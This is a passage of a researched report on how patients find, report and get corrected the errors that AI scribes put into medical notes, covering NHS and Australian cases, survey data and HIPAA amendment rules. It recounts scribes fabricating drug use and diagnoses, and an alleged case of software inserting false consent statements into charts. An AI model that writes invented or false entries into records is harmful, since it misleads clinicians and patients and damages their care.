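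In the demyelination case, an AI scribe dropped the word "null" from a scan result and reversed its meaning. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* relays the case from the Guardian's report on Healthwatch's findings. It may be the same case as the misdiagnosis, but the published accounts don't give enough detail to tell, and they don't explain how the patient found out. Few patients without medical training know what demyelination is, so they would probably need the scan report, or a clinician who had seen it, to spot the error. A patient who compared the note with the report could notice the missing word, though she might not understand "null" either.

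Other cases in the same report vary in how easily a patient could recognise the error. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name, which a patient could catch by comparing the note with the label. Another summary left out a consultant's instruction to ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine, and the patient would have had to remember the instruction to notice it was missing. Another recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant, although that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. A patient who had never taken Prozac would find the line absurd, but one who had been prescribed it by another doctor might read it as correct.

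A patient knows better than anyone else whether she takes Prozac. The Next Web describes the patient as the person least equipped to know what the note should contain, which is fair for a scan result but not for facts like this one.

The clearest case of invented drug use comes from Australia. According to ynet's account of an interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC, a woman let her urologist use an AI scribe because she didn't want to seem difficult. After kidney stone surgery in March, she read the specialist's letter to her family doctor. It said that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never used them, so she could reject this explanation, even though most patients couldn't have judged the medical reasoning.

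The woman was receiving compensation for a work injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use would affect it. After she complained, the urologist apologised in writing and corrected the correspondence, which fairly well establishes that the statement was wrong. It is less certain that AI caused the mistake. The urologist could not determine how the claim got into the letter and thought it came from an error in dictation or transcription. The letter was addressed to another doctor, so a patient who read only her visit notes might never have seen it.

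Jose Saucedo, a patient, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, on 26 November 2025 (Sisson, *Does AI belong in the exam room?*). He alleges that a Sharp clinic used Abridge, an AI scribe, to record his appointment that July without his knowledge. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports a further allegation that the software automatically inserted statements into patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented". Saucedo learned of the recording when he read the allegedly false statement in his visit notes.

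Saucedo alleges that the clinic apologised when he contacted it, acknowledged the recording and told him that the file might stay on the company's servers for about a month. *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* (Becker's) reports that he also wants Sharp to amend his medical records. His lawyers estimate that the clinics may have recorded more than 100,000 people. Sharp declined to comment on the pending case. No court had tested his claims when the reports appeared, so they do not establish that he never consented, that the software wrote the statement, or that the same thing happened to other patients. Abridge's own guidance gives doctors sample wording for asking permission and leaves them to correct the draft.

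Sometimes a patient discovers an error through its consequences. In the summer of 2025, a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. According to rationals in *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, he briefly worried that he had an undiagnosed condition, then decided the letter was an administrative mistake. The next day, a nurse who was about to take his blood questioned the diabetes entry, and they looked at his record together. An AI tool called Annie had recorded a hospital visit for tonsillitis as one for chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and had invented a hospital and its address.

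Annie had summarised the hospital visit for his record, so this was not a scribe error. A representative of the health service called it a one-off human error and said a staff member had spotted problems in the draft but saved the wrong version. Such tools require a clinician to review their output before it goes into a record (Fortune, 2025). The man could have recognised nearly every line as false, but he had no reason to open his record until the letter arrived.

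These cases include only errors that somebody noticed, which may be why most are false statements and only one, the migraine prescription, is clearly an omission. Elizabeth Deveny, who heads the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, told ABC that patients sometimes discover such errors by chance and then struggle to find out where the information came from.

Patients notice some missing information. In a survey that Healthwatch England commissioned, one in four adults had spotted errors in their National Health Service records, including missing diagnoses and medicines, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. The survey covered records in general, not AI-generated notes specifically. Patients can also notice a missing diagnosis or medicine more easily than a missing piece of advice from a ten-minute visit, because diagnoses and medicines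 are lasting facts about their lives.

### Whether patients know that software drafted the note

A patient who knows that software drafted her note might suspect a misheard word where she would otherwise assume that the doctor had misunderstood her. Many patients probably don't know. In Healthwatch's poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the previous twelve months said they weren't aware of an AI scribe being used. Healthwatch says the clinicians may not have been using one, or may not have told patients.

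The first reason probably explains most of the 90%. Only 14% of the British general practitioners whom Blease and colleagues surveyed in August 2025 used AI scribes, though use has probably grown since. The same survey is a better guide to how often doctors tell patients. Of the 141 users, 89 (63%) said they routinely sought consent.

Under English guidance, clinicians should tell patients at the start of the session that an AI scribe is in use, but they do not need opt-in consent. In Australia, Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record* found that practices typically relied on casual spoken questions or signs, and that fewer than 7% of providers who used scribes mentioned them in their privacy policies. A waiting-room sign informs only patients who read it. One person told Healthwatch that their father had thought the conversation would be with another doctor, when a device would be listening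 and taking notes.

In the United States, consent practices vary even within one city. Sisson reports that UC San Diego Health requires written consent every year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit, while Scripps Health, another large provider, declined to discuss whether it used a scribe. According to TechTarget, patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026 over recordings by the same scribe as in the Sharp case, again alleging that nobody had obtained meaningful consent. In *The AI Scribe in Your Doctor's Office*, Liester mentions a September 2026 survey in which 17% of private-practice users never asked patients for consent. The figure needs confirmation because he doesn't name the survey and is a critic of the technology.

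Telling a patient about the recording is also different from labelling the note, because a woman who agrees to a scribe in March may read her note in June without remembering that software drafted it. The son who translates it for her may never have known. The London man's record was clearly marked as the work of Annie, which helped him and the nurse see where the false entry came from, but the label did not keep the entry out of the record or lead him to check.

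It is unknown whether a label makes patients read more carefully. Medical Xpress suggested in 2024 that knowing about a scribe might make people more motivated to look at their records, but offered no data. The opposite effect is also plausible. In Healthwatch's poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the clinician clearly committed to checking the draft, and some patients given that assurance might feel less need to check it themselves.

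Labels could also lead patients to blame the software for mistakes that clinicians made. A patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch that AI-generated notes in the health service's app didn't match what they remembered or had meant to say, and that their doctors had ignored written advice on how to communicate with them. The software may have transcribed the patient's words wrongly, the doctor may have misunderstood them, or both. A label would show that the note began as an AI draft, but not which of these had happened.

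### The missing study

A search found no study that measured how many errors patients detect in AI-drafted notes. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* (2026) describes a review that found patients' experiences were poorly considered. That finding is consistent with a lack of such studies but does not prove it.

The closest evidence covers only part of the question. In audits such as the UC Davis pilot, clinicians or researchers count the errors in AI drafts, and patients don't read the notes. In their 2017 survey, Bell and colleagues asked patients what errors they had found, but clinicians had written the notes and there was no independent count of the errors in them. Healthwatch's stories involve both AI and patients, but they come from 44 self-selected contributors, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

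To measure directly which errors patients recognise, researchers would need to record each visit, have reviewers use the recording to list the errors in the signed note, and ask patients to report errors in the note without seeing that list. The detection rate would be the share of listed errors that patients reported, and it could be calculated separately for false statements and omissions. Researchers could also label half the patients' notes as AI-drafted to test whether disclosure changes how people read them.

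Such a study would need real patients. Several of the audits used actors reading scripts, which can test whether a scribe records a drug name correctly but not whether a woman would notice that her note leaves out an allergy she has had since childhood.

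## Whether patients report the mistakes they see

About half of the patients who find a serious mistake in a note tell their provider about it. The woman whose note wrongly lists chest pain may recognise the error immediately, but it will stay there unless she tells someone who can change it. The figure comes from surveys about notes that clinicians wrote themselves, and none asked about AI scribes.

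### How many speak up

Lam, Bourgeois and colleagues (2020), in *Speaking up about patient-perceived serious visit note errors*, surveyed patients and families at two academic medical centres in the north-eastern United States in 2016. Those invited had an active portal account and at least one visit note from the previous twelve months. Responses came from 6,913 adult patients (28% of those invited) and 3,672 families of child patients (17%). Of the 8,648 respondents who had read a note, 1,434 (17%) had seen at least one mistake. Of these, 627 thought the mistake was serious, and 342 of them (55%) contacted their provider.

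Out of every hundred readers, about 17 saw a mistake, seven saw a serious one and four told the provider about the serious one. The true share who report mistakes may be lower, since people who answer a survey about their notes are probably more likely to contact the clinic than people who ignore it. The follow-up also leaves out mistakes that patients wrongly thought trivial, such as a discontinued blood thinner still on a medication list.

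Patients mostly kept quiet for some other reason than indifference, because 93% of respondents agreed that reporting mistakes makes care safer.

Norwegian patients behaved similarly. In *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, about half of those who had found an error or omission took no action (55% of mental health patients and 49% of the others), although most thought such faults were serious. About a quarter in each group raised the matter at their next visit. The comparison with Lam's survey is only rough, because this survey counted omissions and the two did not ask about the same set of mistakes.

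### What holds patients back

In Lam's survey, the most common barrier to reporting a mistake was not knowing how, which 61% named, while 34% did not want to seem like a "troublemaker". AHRQ PSNet's *Speaking up about patient-perceived serious visit note errors* (2021), a US government agency's summary of the study, also lists a lack of perceived support as a barrier.

A clinic could deal with the first barrier fairly easily, for example by adding a line to each note that tells patients whom to contact. Fear of being a nuisance is harder to remove, because the patient will probably need the same doctor again. Lam and colleagues similarly consider it achievable to provide a clear way to report, but more difficult to create a culture that supports patients who use it. They also collected 476 written suggestions from respondents, who gave practical advice and proposed new ways for clinics to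 work with patients on accuracy.

Fear of consequences sometimes has a basis. *PReSaFe*, a study of why patients do or don't give feedback on the safety of their care, describes a patient who complained about a painful epidural. The nurse responsible lost her job, and the patient felt that a senior nurse, who used to get a lift to work with the dismissed nurse, treated them badly on later visits. "You just don't complain anymore," the patient said. Other participants saw no reason to fear reprisals. Complaining about treatment is also more serious than pointing out a wrong word in a note, so patients who report documentation errors probably run less risk.

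An AI scribe might make this conversation easier, because "the software misheard me" is less awkward to tell a doctor than "you got this wrong". But this would help only patients who know that software drafted the note, and the doctor who signed it may still hear the remark as a complaint about careless checking.

Respondents who identified as Black, Asian, "other" or more than one race had half the odds of white respondents of reporting a serious mistake (odds ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.97). If 60 in 100 white patients had contacted their provider about one, about 43 in 100 patients in the combined group would have done so. The confidence interval is wide, so the real difference could be very large or almost nothing.

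People in poorer health also had lower odds of reporting (0.58, 0.37 to 0.90). This is worrying because in the 2017 survey by Bell and colleagues, patients in fair or poor health were nearly twice as likely as healthier ones to find a serious mistake. The patients with the most to correct therefore seem to be among the least likely to report mistakes. They may be too tired, too busy with treatment, or more afraid of upsetting the people they depend on, but the published figures don't show why.

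### Younger patients

Teenagers and young adults report errors in their notes less often than older patients do. A study that OpenNotes summarises compared 332 patients aged 13 to 25 with 6,914 older adults. It used a 2016 survey at two American academic hospitals, which appears to be the same survey Lam used. More than 85% of each group had read at least one note in the past year, and similar shares had found definite or possible errors. A smaller share of the young patients had told anyone about the errors, and they cited gaps in their knowledge and a fear of conflict as reasons.

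*Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* reports that 60 of 218 portal users aged 15 to 19 in Sweden (28%) had found an error in their record, and that 55 of 86 had done nothing about it. The 86 probably include some who had found an omission, as 20% of these users had, according to AHRQ PSNet.

In *The Effect of Using a Client-Accessible Health Record on Perceived Quality*, an interview study, parents thought it more important to correct errors than their teenagers did. But parents can only report errors in notes they can see. In Sweden, according to Hagström and colleagues, guardians lose access when the child turns 13, and patients normally gain their own at 16. Children aged 13 to 15 can apply for early access but rarely do, so for about three years there is usually nobody in the family who can check the notes online.

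### What patients say they would do

Patients are much more willing to report errors in theory than in practice. *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* surveyed by email people registered with a portal in north-west London between July 2018 and July 2019, and analysed answers from 445 who had used it. Asked what they would like to be able to do if they saw an error, 272 (61.1%) wanted to flag it to a health professional, 91 (20.4%) wanted to correct it themselves, 57 (12.8%) were unsure and 16 (3.6%) would do nothing.

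That 3.6% is far below the half who did nothing in Norway. The question was hypothetical and asked what people would like to be able to do, so respondents didn't have to find out how or worry about the doctor's reaction. The questionnaire also reminded them that it was important to contact their clinical team about any error they noticed, which may have pushed some towards the responsible answer. Only 1,083 of the 27,411 people registered with the portal responded.

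Of the 91 people who wanted to make corrections themselves, 88 felt comfortable correcting their personal information and 58 a medication dose, but only 33 would have corrected a physician's notes and 31 a diagnosis. AI scribes draft the physician's notes. Most patients seem to want someone to act on what they say rather than to rewrite the doctor's text themselves.

Native English speakers had about 3.5 times the odds of others of wanting to flag an error rather than do nothing. This estimate is very uncertain (interval 1.11 to 10.78) because only 58 respondents had another first language and few people overall chose to do nothing. It fits American evidence that patients with other first languages open their notes less often and report fewer serious mistakes. People with lower digital health literacy scores had more trouble understanding the record but were not clearly less willing to get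 it corrected.

### The routes open to a patient

A patient who has read her note on the portal can usually send a message there too, quoting the wrong sentence and correcting it. This gives her a dated record of what she told the clinic. In the United States, 79% of portal users messaged a provider through their portal in 2024, according to Health IT Answers' *How Digitization of Patient Access Empowered Patients*. But she has to know that she can ask for a correction by message, and she may not be able to choose who reads it. Patients who use Sweden's national portal can write to a clinic but not to a particular professional, and the thread closes once the clinic has replied, so a patient who disagrees with the reply has to start a new one.

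A phone call is a good way to report an urgent mistake, such as a wrong dose in a note that another doctor is about to use. But the patient has to call while the clinic is open and explain to whoever answers which note is wrong and how. The doctor then depends on that person to write it down accurately.

Waiting for the next visit takes the least effort, which may be why a quarter of the Norwegian patients did so. But the patient then has to remember the mistake, use part of the appointment to discuss it and tell the doctor face to face. The most serious drawback is the delay. If the next visit is six months away, other clinicians may have copied the error in the meantime, and the AI scribe's supplier may have deleted the recording that could have settled a disagreement.

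The patient can also go to the hospital's or clinic's records office, which normally handles formal requests for amendment. This probably takes the most effort, since she has to make her case in writing to an office she may never have heard of.

Staff disagree about how patients should report mistakes. *Provider and information technology operations staff perspectives* found that everyone questioned named the records office or the provider as the place to ask for a change. Clinicians suggested portal messages and thought check-in before an appointment was a good time to ask, while IT staff stressed that the records office needed to be involved. All agreed that a provider had to approve any change to medical data. The lack of an agreed route may help explain why 61% of Lam's respondents named not knowing how to report a mistake as a barrier.

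A structured form attached to the note removes much of the guesswork from reporting a mistake. A few American clinics have tested one, including three centres that tried the online version described in *A patient and family reporting system for perceived ambulatory note mistakes* (Bourgeois, Fossa and colleagues, 2019). *What Patients Value About Reading Visit Notes* (Gerard, Fossa and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier pilot in a Boston primary care practice. A link called "My Feedback" at the end of each note opened a form with nine questions, including whether the patient had understood the note and had seen anything inaccurate. Family members and other carers could also fill it in. Patients didn't need to choose a recipient or identify the note, because they could open the form only from the note.

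Several patients liked the form because it eased the worries that kept others silent. One valued being able to react to a provider confidentially "without 'causing trouble'", and another was glad not to have to ask embarrassing questions face to face. Confidentiality was limited, since the clinic told patients that it might contact them and their provider about a safety concern. Some limit like this is necessary for a report to lead to a correction, because nobody can correct a note without knowing whose it is.

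### How many American portal users have asked for a correction

The best national figure from before the information-blocking rule is that 6.5% of US adults who had recently used a portal had also used their online record in the past twelve months to request the correction of inaccurate information. *Prevalence and Factors Associated with Patient-Requested Corrections to the Medical Record* drew this figure from the 2017 and 2019 editions of a federal survey, in which 125 of 1,657 recent portal users reported such a request. The percentage is weighted to match the population.

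The federal survey's figure excludes anyone who telephoned or spoke to the doctor, and it covers the whole record, including addresses and medication lists. Dividing it by Bell's 21% wouldn't give the share of patients who act, because Bell asked whether patients had ever found mistakes in their notes, while the federal survey asked about requests in a single year.

Patients who opened the portal ten or more times a year had higher odds of asking for a correction (adjusted odds ratio 3.39), and so did those who had entered their own health information (6.43). The second result may be partly circular, because a patient who types in a missing allergy could count that as both adding information and asking for a correction. Education made no clear difference.

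The federal survey's results by race differ from Lam's, possibly because the two surveys counted different people. In the federal survey, Black respondents had more than twice the odds of white respondents of having requested a correction, though the difference was no longer clear after adjustment for other factors (odds ratio 1.81, interval 0.80 to 4.12). That survey included every portal user, while Lam looked only at those who had already found a serious mistake. If Black patients had more mistakes in their records, they could request more corrections overall and still leave a larger share of mistakes unreported. Neither survey is large enough to settle this.

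By 2024, 10% of portal users used the portal to correct errors and 80% used it to view clinical notes, according to Health IT Answers. More people probably ask for corrections now than before the rule, but the two surveys may have worded the question differently. Some of the other 90% may have seen no errors, and some may have had a portal with no feature for reporting them. *Individuals' Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* reports that the share of people who were offered online access to their records and used it rose from 38% in 2020 to 65% in 2024. Even if the proportion who ask for corrections had stayed the same, clinics would be receiving many more requests.

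### Sweden's comment function

Hagström and colleagues analysed comments that patients had written in Sweden's national portal. From 2015 to 2021, patients in all 21 regions could attach a comment of up to 500 characters to a note. The comments were private by default. Only patients in Uppsala, a region of about 400,000 people, could choose to show them to clinicians, because the other regions lacked the technical means. When a patient shared a comment, a small symbol appeared in the clinician's record system.

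Over those years, 659 patients, or about 1.65 per 1,000 inhabitants, left 1,670 comments for clinicians to see. Fifteen comments were meaningless, such as the word "test". Just over a third of the rest (590) concerned perceived inaccuracies, or roughly a hundred a year for the whole region. That is very few in a country where more than a third of the portal users who answered a 2022 survey said they had found errors in their records.

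The design largely explains the low number. Patients had to find an administration page and switch the function on every time they logged in. Few people knew the function existed, because it was not widely advertised. Someone who noticed a wrong drug while reading a note would have had to leave the note, turn on the function, find the note again and then write the comment. Each note could take only one comment, so a patient who later found a second mistake had to add it to the first comment.

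The function's purpose was unclear too. One suggestion was that patients could note things to bring up at their next visit, but they used it for almost anything. More than half of the comments (57.3%) had nothing to do with what the note said. Patients reported how they were getting on, asked for painkillers, gave new contact details and complained about rude doctors. Some began with a greeting and the clinician's name, as in a letter. A clinician would have had to read through all of this to find the mistakes patients reported.

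A small group of patients wrote many of the comments. One patient left 99, while half of all users left no more than two. The 74 patients who mentioned mental health care in at least one comment made up 11% of users but wrote 30% of the comments. Their comments were more often negative (63.2%, compared with 33.5% for everyone else). One wrote that a note from a psychiatric emergency room was full of mistakes, including a move between cities the patient had never mentioned and an eating disorder the patient did not have.

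Clinicians had no duty to read patients' comments, because a legal process before the launch had established that the comments were not public information. Otherwise, clinicians would have had to read them and act where necessary, for example when a patient described symptoms that needed immediate treatment. The ruling spared clinicians extra work, but patients could believe they were reaching their doctor when they might not be. Some patients seem to have realised this. Others asked for medication or wrote about suicidal thoughts, and nobody was responsible for seeing those messages in time. Swedish clinicians had warned when the function began that it could give a false impression of dialogue.

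People were probably still more willing to write when a clinician might read their comments. Patients across Sweden wrote 5,154 private comments in the same period. Per inhabitant, people in Uppsala wrote about eight times as many comments for clinicians as people in Sweden as a whole wrote for themselves. Uppsala's patients had also had online access for longer than anyone else's, which may explain part of the difference.

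The function disappeared nationally at the end of 2021, after portal updates made its underlying technology obsolete, and it has not returned. Hagström and colleagues recommend that any replacement be built into the page where patients read their notes, state its purpose, direct complaints and other requests elsewhere, and let patients ask for a response. The Boston form already had several of these features.

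Nobody collected feedback from patients or clinicians while the Swedish function was running or after it ended, so the researchers don't know whether clinicians opened any of the 590 comments about inaccuracies or corrected any notes because of them.

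## How reported corrections are handled

Suppose an AI scribe writes in a draft visit note that a patient uses cocaine at weekends, though she has never tried it and nobody mentioned drugs during the visit, and her doctor signs the note. When she reads it, she can message him and leave the correction to his judgement, or she can formally request an amendment under HIPAA, which entitles her to a written answer by a deadline. In the few studies that counted, clinicians acted on about half to two thirds of the corrections patients asked for, but all of those studies looked at notes and records from before AI scribes.

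### A message and an addendum

A patient's message about an error goes to the practice's inbox, where a nurse or an assistant may read it before the doctor does. UCSF Health, a university health system in San Francisco, advises patients to contact their care team if anything in a note doesn't look right, so that staff can review the note and change it if necessary. The advice includes no deadline.

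The doctor then has to decide whether she is right. He may remember that drugs never came up. If he doesn't, he can check her record for an earlier drug history or a test result, and the transcript or recording if either still exists. He also overlooked the line when he signed the note, so he may find it awkward to agree with her.

If the doctor agrees that the note is wrong, he usually writes an addendum, a dated correction that leaves the original wording in place because other clinicians may already have relied on it. The addendum should say outright that the original statement is wrong, for example "The statement that the patient uses cocaine is wrong; she never has." If he writes only "Patient denies cocaine use," the original line will still look like his own finding, because doctors routinely write "denies" when a patient answers no. He should also mention that the line came from a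 software draft, or a later reader may suspect that the patient admitted to drug use and then took it back.

An addendum suits omissions better than fabrications. It can supply a symptom the scribe left out, but if the scribe invented a drug habit, the false line stays in place, often near the top of the note, while the correction may come at the end. Some record systems let a clinician replace the visible text and keep the earlier version in the background, which is better for a patient whose note contains a fabrication.

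The informal route is quick and needs no form, but it doesn't protect the patient if the doctor refuses or doesn't answer. In the Norwegian survey, *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, patients who tried to get mistakes corrected generally found it difficult. One asked a therapist to remove a description of the patient as "disinterested and absent" and received no reply. Some of the Americans whom Bell and colleagues surveyed in 2017 also described corrections that were never made.

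### When clinics ask for reports

Patients seem to do better where the clinic has invited reports. Sigall Bell, who led the 2017 survey, also led a one-year pilot at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, apparently the one that tested the "My Feedback" form. According to Health Data Management's *OpenNotes online reporting tool enhances patient engagement, safety*, the hospital invited 6,225 patients, 44% of them read their notes, and about one in twelve of these readers used the form, sending 260 reports.

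In 23% of the reports (about 60), patients raised a potential safety concern, nearly always a possible mistake in the note. Clinicians who reviewed these judged 64% to be definite or possible safety concerns. Of the cases staff confirmed with the patient, 57% led to a change in the record or in care.

Neither percentage shows how often patients were right. A clinician can judge that a wrong dose would be dangerous without finding out whether the recorded dose is wrong. The 57% covers only cases that staff confirmed with the patient. If staff confirmed all 60 or so, the pilot produced about 34 changes, and if they confirmed fewer, it produced fewer.

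The pilot showed that clinicians could cope with the reports. None of them said that the form made their workflow or their relationships with patients worse, though it brought in only about 60 concerns in a year, too few to cause much disruption. That was still a much higher rate of reporting than in the hospital's own outpatient system, which clinicians use to report cases of patient harm.

Bourgeois and colleagues tested a similar form on a larger scale. They collected 1,440 reports from an adult medical centre, a children's medical centre and a hospital network, and 27% identified a possible inaccuracy. Of these, 55% at the adult centre and 67% at the children's centre led to a change in the record or in care. The researchers had no such data for the hospital network. The two centres made roughly 200 changes in response to about 1,180 reports.

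The remaining cases were not necessarily refusals, since a clinician may have found that the note was right or that the mistake was too small to matter. The figures also combine changes to the record with changes to care, so they don't show how many notes the clinicians corrected. A doctor who learns that a patient has stopped taking a drug might cancel the next prescription without correcting the old note.

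Missing information made up 15% of the possible inaccuracies, which is relevant to AI scribes because their drafts often omit information. Gerard and colleagues report that patients in the earlier Boston pilot valued the chance to add missing details.

Corrections to medication lists are simpler to assess because a pharmacist can check them against other evidence. For The Record, a trade magazine for health records staff, describes a pilot at Geisinger Health System in Pennsylvania in which patients reviewed their lists before a visit. Patients asked for a change on 89% of the completed forms. Pharmacists accepted 67% of the changes when they spoke to the patient by phone and 51% when they couldn't reach the patient. The calls may have helped pharmacists confirm changes, although the patients who answered could have differed from those who didn't.

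Clinics in these pilots had asked for criticism, and patients who raise a problem uninvited may get a different response. *Patient-informed exploration of the aftermath of a diagnostic problem or mistake* (Gleason, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of a national sample of Americans about missed, delayed or otherwise faulty diagnoses. Of the 1,204 people who reported one and said whether anyone at the place where it happened had acknowledged it, 35.9% said someone had. The most common answer to an open question about what clinicians did afterwards was that they did nothing.

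Clinics may find notes easier to correct than diagnoses, because admitting a wrong diagnosis is more serious and carries more legal risk. The survey also relies entirely on the accounts of patients and relatives. Still, it suggests that the pilots' results are too optimistic a guide to ordinary clinics.

### The formal request

If the doctor refuses or doesn't reply, the patient can request an amendment under section 164.526 of the HIPAA regulations, *Amendment of protected health information* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). This right covers protected health information (PHI) in the designated record set for as long as the provider keeps it. d3rx's *Amendment of PHI*, a compliance glossary last reviewed in May 2026, gives the same time limits as the regulation.

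Under HIPAA, the clinic may require a written request with a reason, but only if it has told patients so in advance. A portal message that asks for a correction and explains why might therefore count as a formal request. The regulation doesn't mention portal messages, so it would be safer for the patient to say in the message that she is requesting an amendment under HIPAA.

The clinic has 60 days from receiving a patient's correction request to act on it. It can extend this once by 30 days if, within the first 60, it writes to the patient to explain the delay and give a date by which it will act. The patient may wait up to 90 days, and the regulation has no faster procedure for dangerous errors.

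If the clinic accepts the request, it must identify the affected records and attach the amendment or link to it. It doesn't have to delete anything, so a successful formal request may leave her with the same result as an addendum, where the cocaine line stays in place with a correction attached. The main advantage of a formal request is that the clinic must tell others about the correction.

The clinic may refuse on four grounds:

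- It did not create the information. If the cocaine line came from another hospital's letter, the patient has to go to that hospital, unless she can give a reasonable basis for believing that the author is no longer available, for example because the practice has closed. The clinic can hardly use this ground for a line in a note that its own doctor signed, even if software wrote the line.
- The information is not part of the designated record set. A signed note is, but UCSF Health treats the scribe's recording as outside it. A patient there would have no right under this section to correct the recording.
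- The patient has no right to inspect the information. This covers a therapist's separate psychotherapy notes, for example.
- The information is accurate and complete. A patient can therefore challenge an omission even if every sentence in the note is true.

HIPAA lets a clinic refuse to amend a record that is already accurate and complete. This ground matters most in a dispute over facts, and the clinic itself decides whether it applies. When a provider refuses access to a record on certain grounds, the patient can have the decision reviewed by a health professional who took no part in it. The amendment rule doesn't provide for such a review. A patient whose amendment request is refused can complain to the clinic or to the Department of Health and Human Services.

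A clinic that refuses a correction must explain why in writing, in plain language. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, though the clinic may set a reasonable limit on its length. If the clinic writes a rebuttal, it must send the patient a copy. The clinic must link the request, the refusal, and any statement or rebuttal to the disputed entry, and include them, or an accurate summary, whenever it later discloses that entry.

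If she doesn't write a statement, the clinic has to send her request and its refusal with the record only if she asks. So if she gives up after the refusal, the next hospital may receive the line about cocaine without any sign that she disputed it. Filing a statement also has a drawback, because the word "cocaine" then appears in several documents instead of one.

In the UK, a patient can use the right to rectification in Article 16 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The organisation that holds the record normally has one month to respond, and up to two more if the request is complex. The patient can ask it to limit its use of the disputed information while checking its accuracy, an option that HIPAA's amendment rule does not offer. If the organisation makes a correction, it must tell everyone it has shared the information with, unless that is impossible or would take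 disproportionate effort.

*A Nordic Perspective on Patient Online Record Access* describes another approach, the European Commission's proposal for a European Health Data Space, which would let people add information to their own records, marked as theirs. A patient could then write, without anyone's permission, that she has never used cocaine, but the doctor's line would remain beside hers. Few systems offered anything similar when the article appeared. Finns could save health data from certain apps, but health professionals could not yet see it.

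### How often formal requests succeed

Hanauer, Preib and colleagues (2014), in *Patient-initiated electronic health record amendment requests*, examined every request in the archive of the University of Michigan Health System from March 2006 to December 2012. Patients had to obtain a form from the records department. The department then identified the disputed documents and passed the request to the clinicians responsible for them. The archive held 205 forms from 181 patients, containing 818 separate requests. Clinicians approved 49.6% of the requests and refused 47.8%, and the rest had an unclear outcome or ended in some other way.

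| Patient's reason | Requests | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| The information is wrong | 636 | 49.7% |
| Something important is missing | 128 | 58.6% |
| The information is correct, but the patient wants it removed | 54 | 27.8% |

The last row contains requests in which the researchers judged the disputed information to be valid. These include 14 requests to remove statements about drug-seeking, 13 of which clinicians refused. In one refused request about drug use, the patient wrote that he had touched cocaine with open sores on his hand and did not use illegal drugs. The clinician replied that the record included both a positive urine test and his denial. In another, the state's prescription database suggested that a patient was getting opioids from several sources, and she denied ever running out of medication early.

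A patient whose AI-generated note wrongly says she uses cocaine has to ask for a correction from a doctor who may have heard many such denials. She is still in a better position than the patients in these two Michigan cases, because their clinicians had a test result or a database entry to rely on, while her doctor has only a sentence the AI wrote. He should ask what that sentence was based on before he asks whether she is telling the truth.

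A clinician's decision to approve or refuse a correction doesn't prove whether the patient was right. In one Michigan case, a clinician first declined a change, then made it to stop the patient's emails. Others refused because they couldn't check the request. One wrote "No recollection of this case from 5 years ago", and two answered that the clinician who had seen the patient no longer worked there. In 22 of the 51 refusals with a personal explanation, the only reason given was that the information was correct.

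Clinicians were much more likely to approve requests about information patients had seen on the portal or in a printed visit summary, approving 35 of 36. At the time, the Michigan portal and summaries did not include clinicians' notes, but patients could see medication lists, allergies and family history. Patients know most of these facts well, and they would also know that an invented drug habit was false, even though it appears in a note.

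Formal requests were rare. The forms equaled about 0.2% of the requests for copies of records in the same period, or roughly one for every 5,000 patients. Some early forms are missing because the department didn't archive everything until July 2008. The study also excludes corrections that doctors made after a conversation or a message. Many patients may not have known they could ask. According to For The Record, requests for amendments increased as patients gained better access to records, so clinics probably receive more of them now.

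### Correcting the copies

By the time the clinic corrects the note, the false line may be in other places. Suppose the doctor sent the note to a pain specialist, who then decided against prescribing an opioid, and the patient's insurer also has a copy. When the clinic accepts an amendment, it must ask the patient whom to tell and get her agreement. It must then make reasonable efforts, within a reasonable time, to inform those people and anyone else it knows has the information and may have relied on it, or might foreseeably do so, to her detriment.

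A specialist or hospital that receives the clinic's notice must also amend its own record if HIPAA covers it, as it does most American health care providers and health insurers. The clinic may have to tell a life insurer about the correction too, but HIPAA doesn't cover life insurers, so its amendment rule doesn't require them to change their files.

The duty depends on what the clinic and the patient know. A hospital may have fetched the note through a record-exchange network without anyone at the clinic noticing. The specialist may have repeated the cocaine line in a letter to a third doctor the clinic has never heard of. The patient can help by checking her other portals for the same claim and listing every place she finds it.

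These duties apply when the clinic accepts a request for amendment. If the doctor instead corrects the note after an informal message, he might add an addendum without sending it to anyone, and the pain specialist would keep the old version. The patient can ask him to send the corrected note to everyone who received the first one. If he doesn't, she has a good reason to make a formal request even though he already agrees with her.

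Copied errors can also be harder to correct. In seven of the 51 Michigan refusals with a personal explanation, the clinician refused because the disputed statement came from earlier records. One wrote that the sentence was "copied in its entirety" from another doctor's admission note, which explains where it came from but doesn't show that it is true. The patient then has to find the first document that contains the claim and have it corrected there. If an AI scribe wrote that document, the clinician who signed it may not remember the claim.

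### Disputes after the recording is gone

If the doctor doesn't remember whether cocaine came up, the recording could show whether it did. The audio is better evidence than the transcript, which may contain the same mishearing as the note. If the transcript doesn't mention drugs at all, though, it is enough, since that suggests the error arose when the software wrote the summary.

*Medical Malpractice and AI Scribing Apps*, a guide from the clinician-education company Hippo Education, describes apps that store the recording so that clinicians can check it if someone disputes the note. But clinics often don't keep recordings for long. UCSF Health permanently deletes them within 30 days. A patient there who formally requests a correction on the day of her visit might not get an answer until day 60, a month after the best evidence was deleted.

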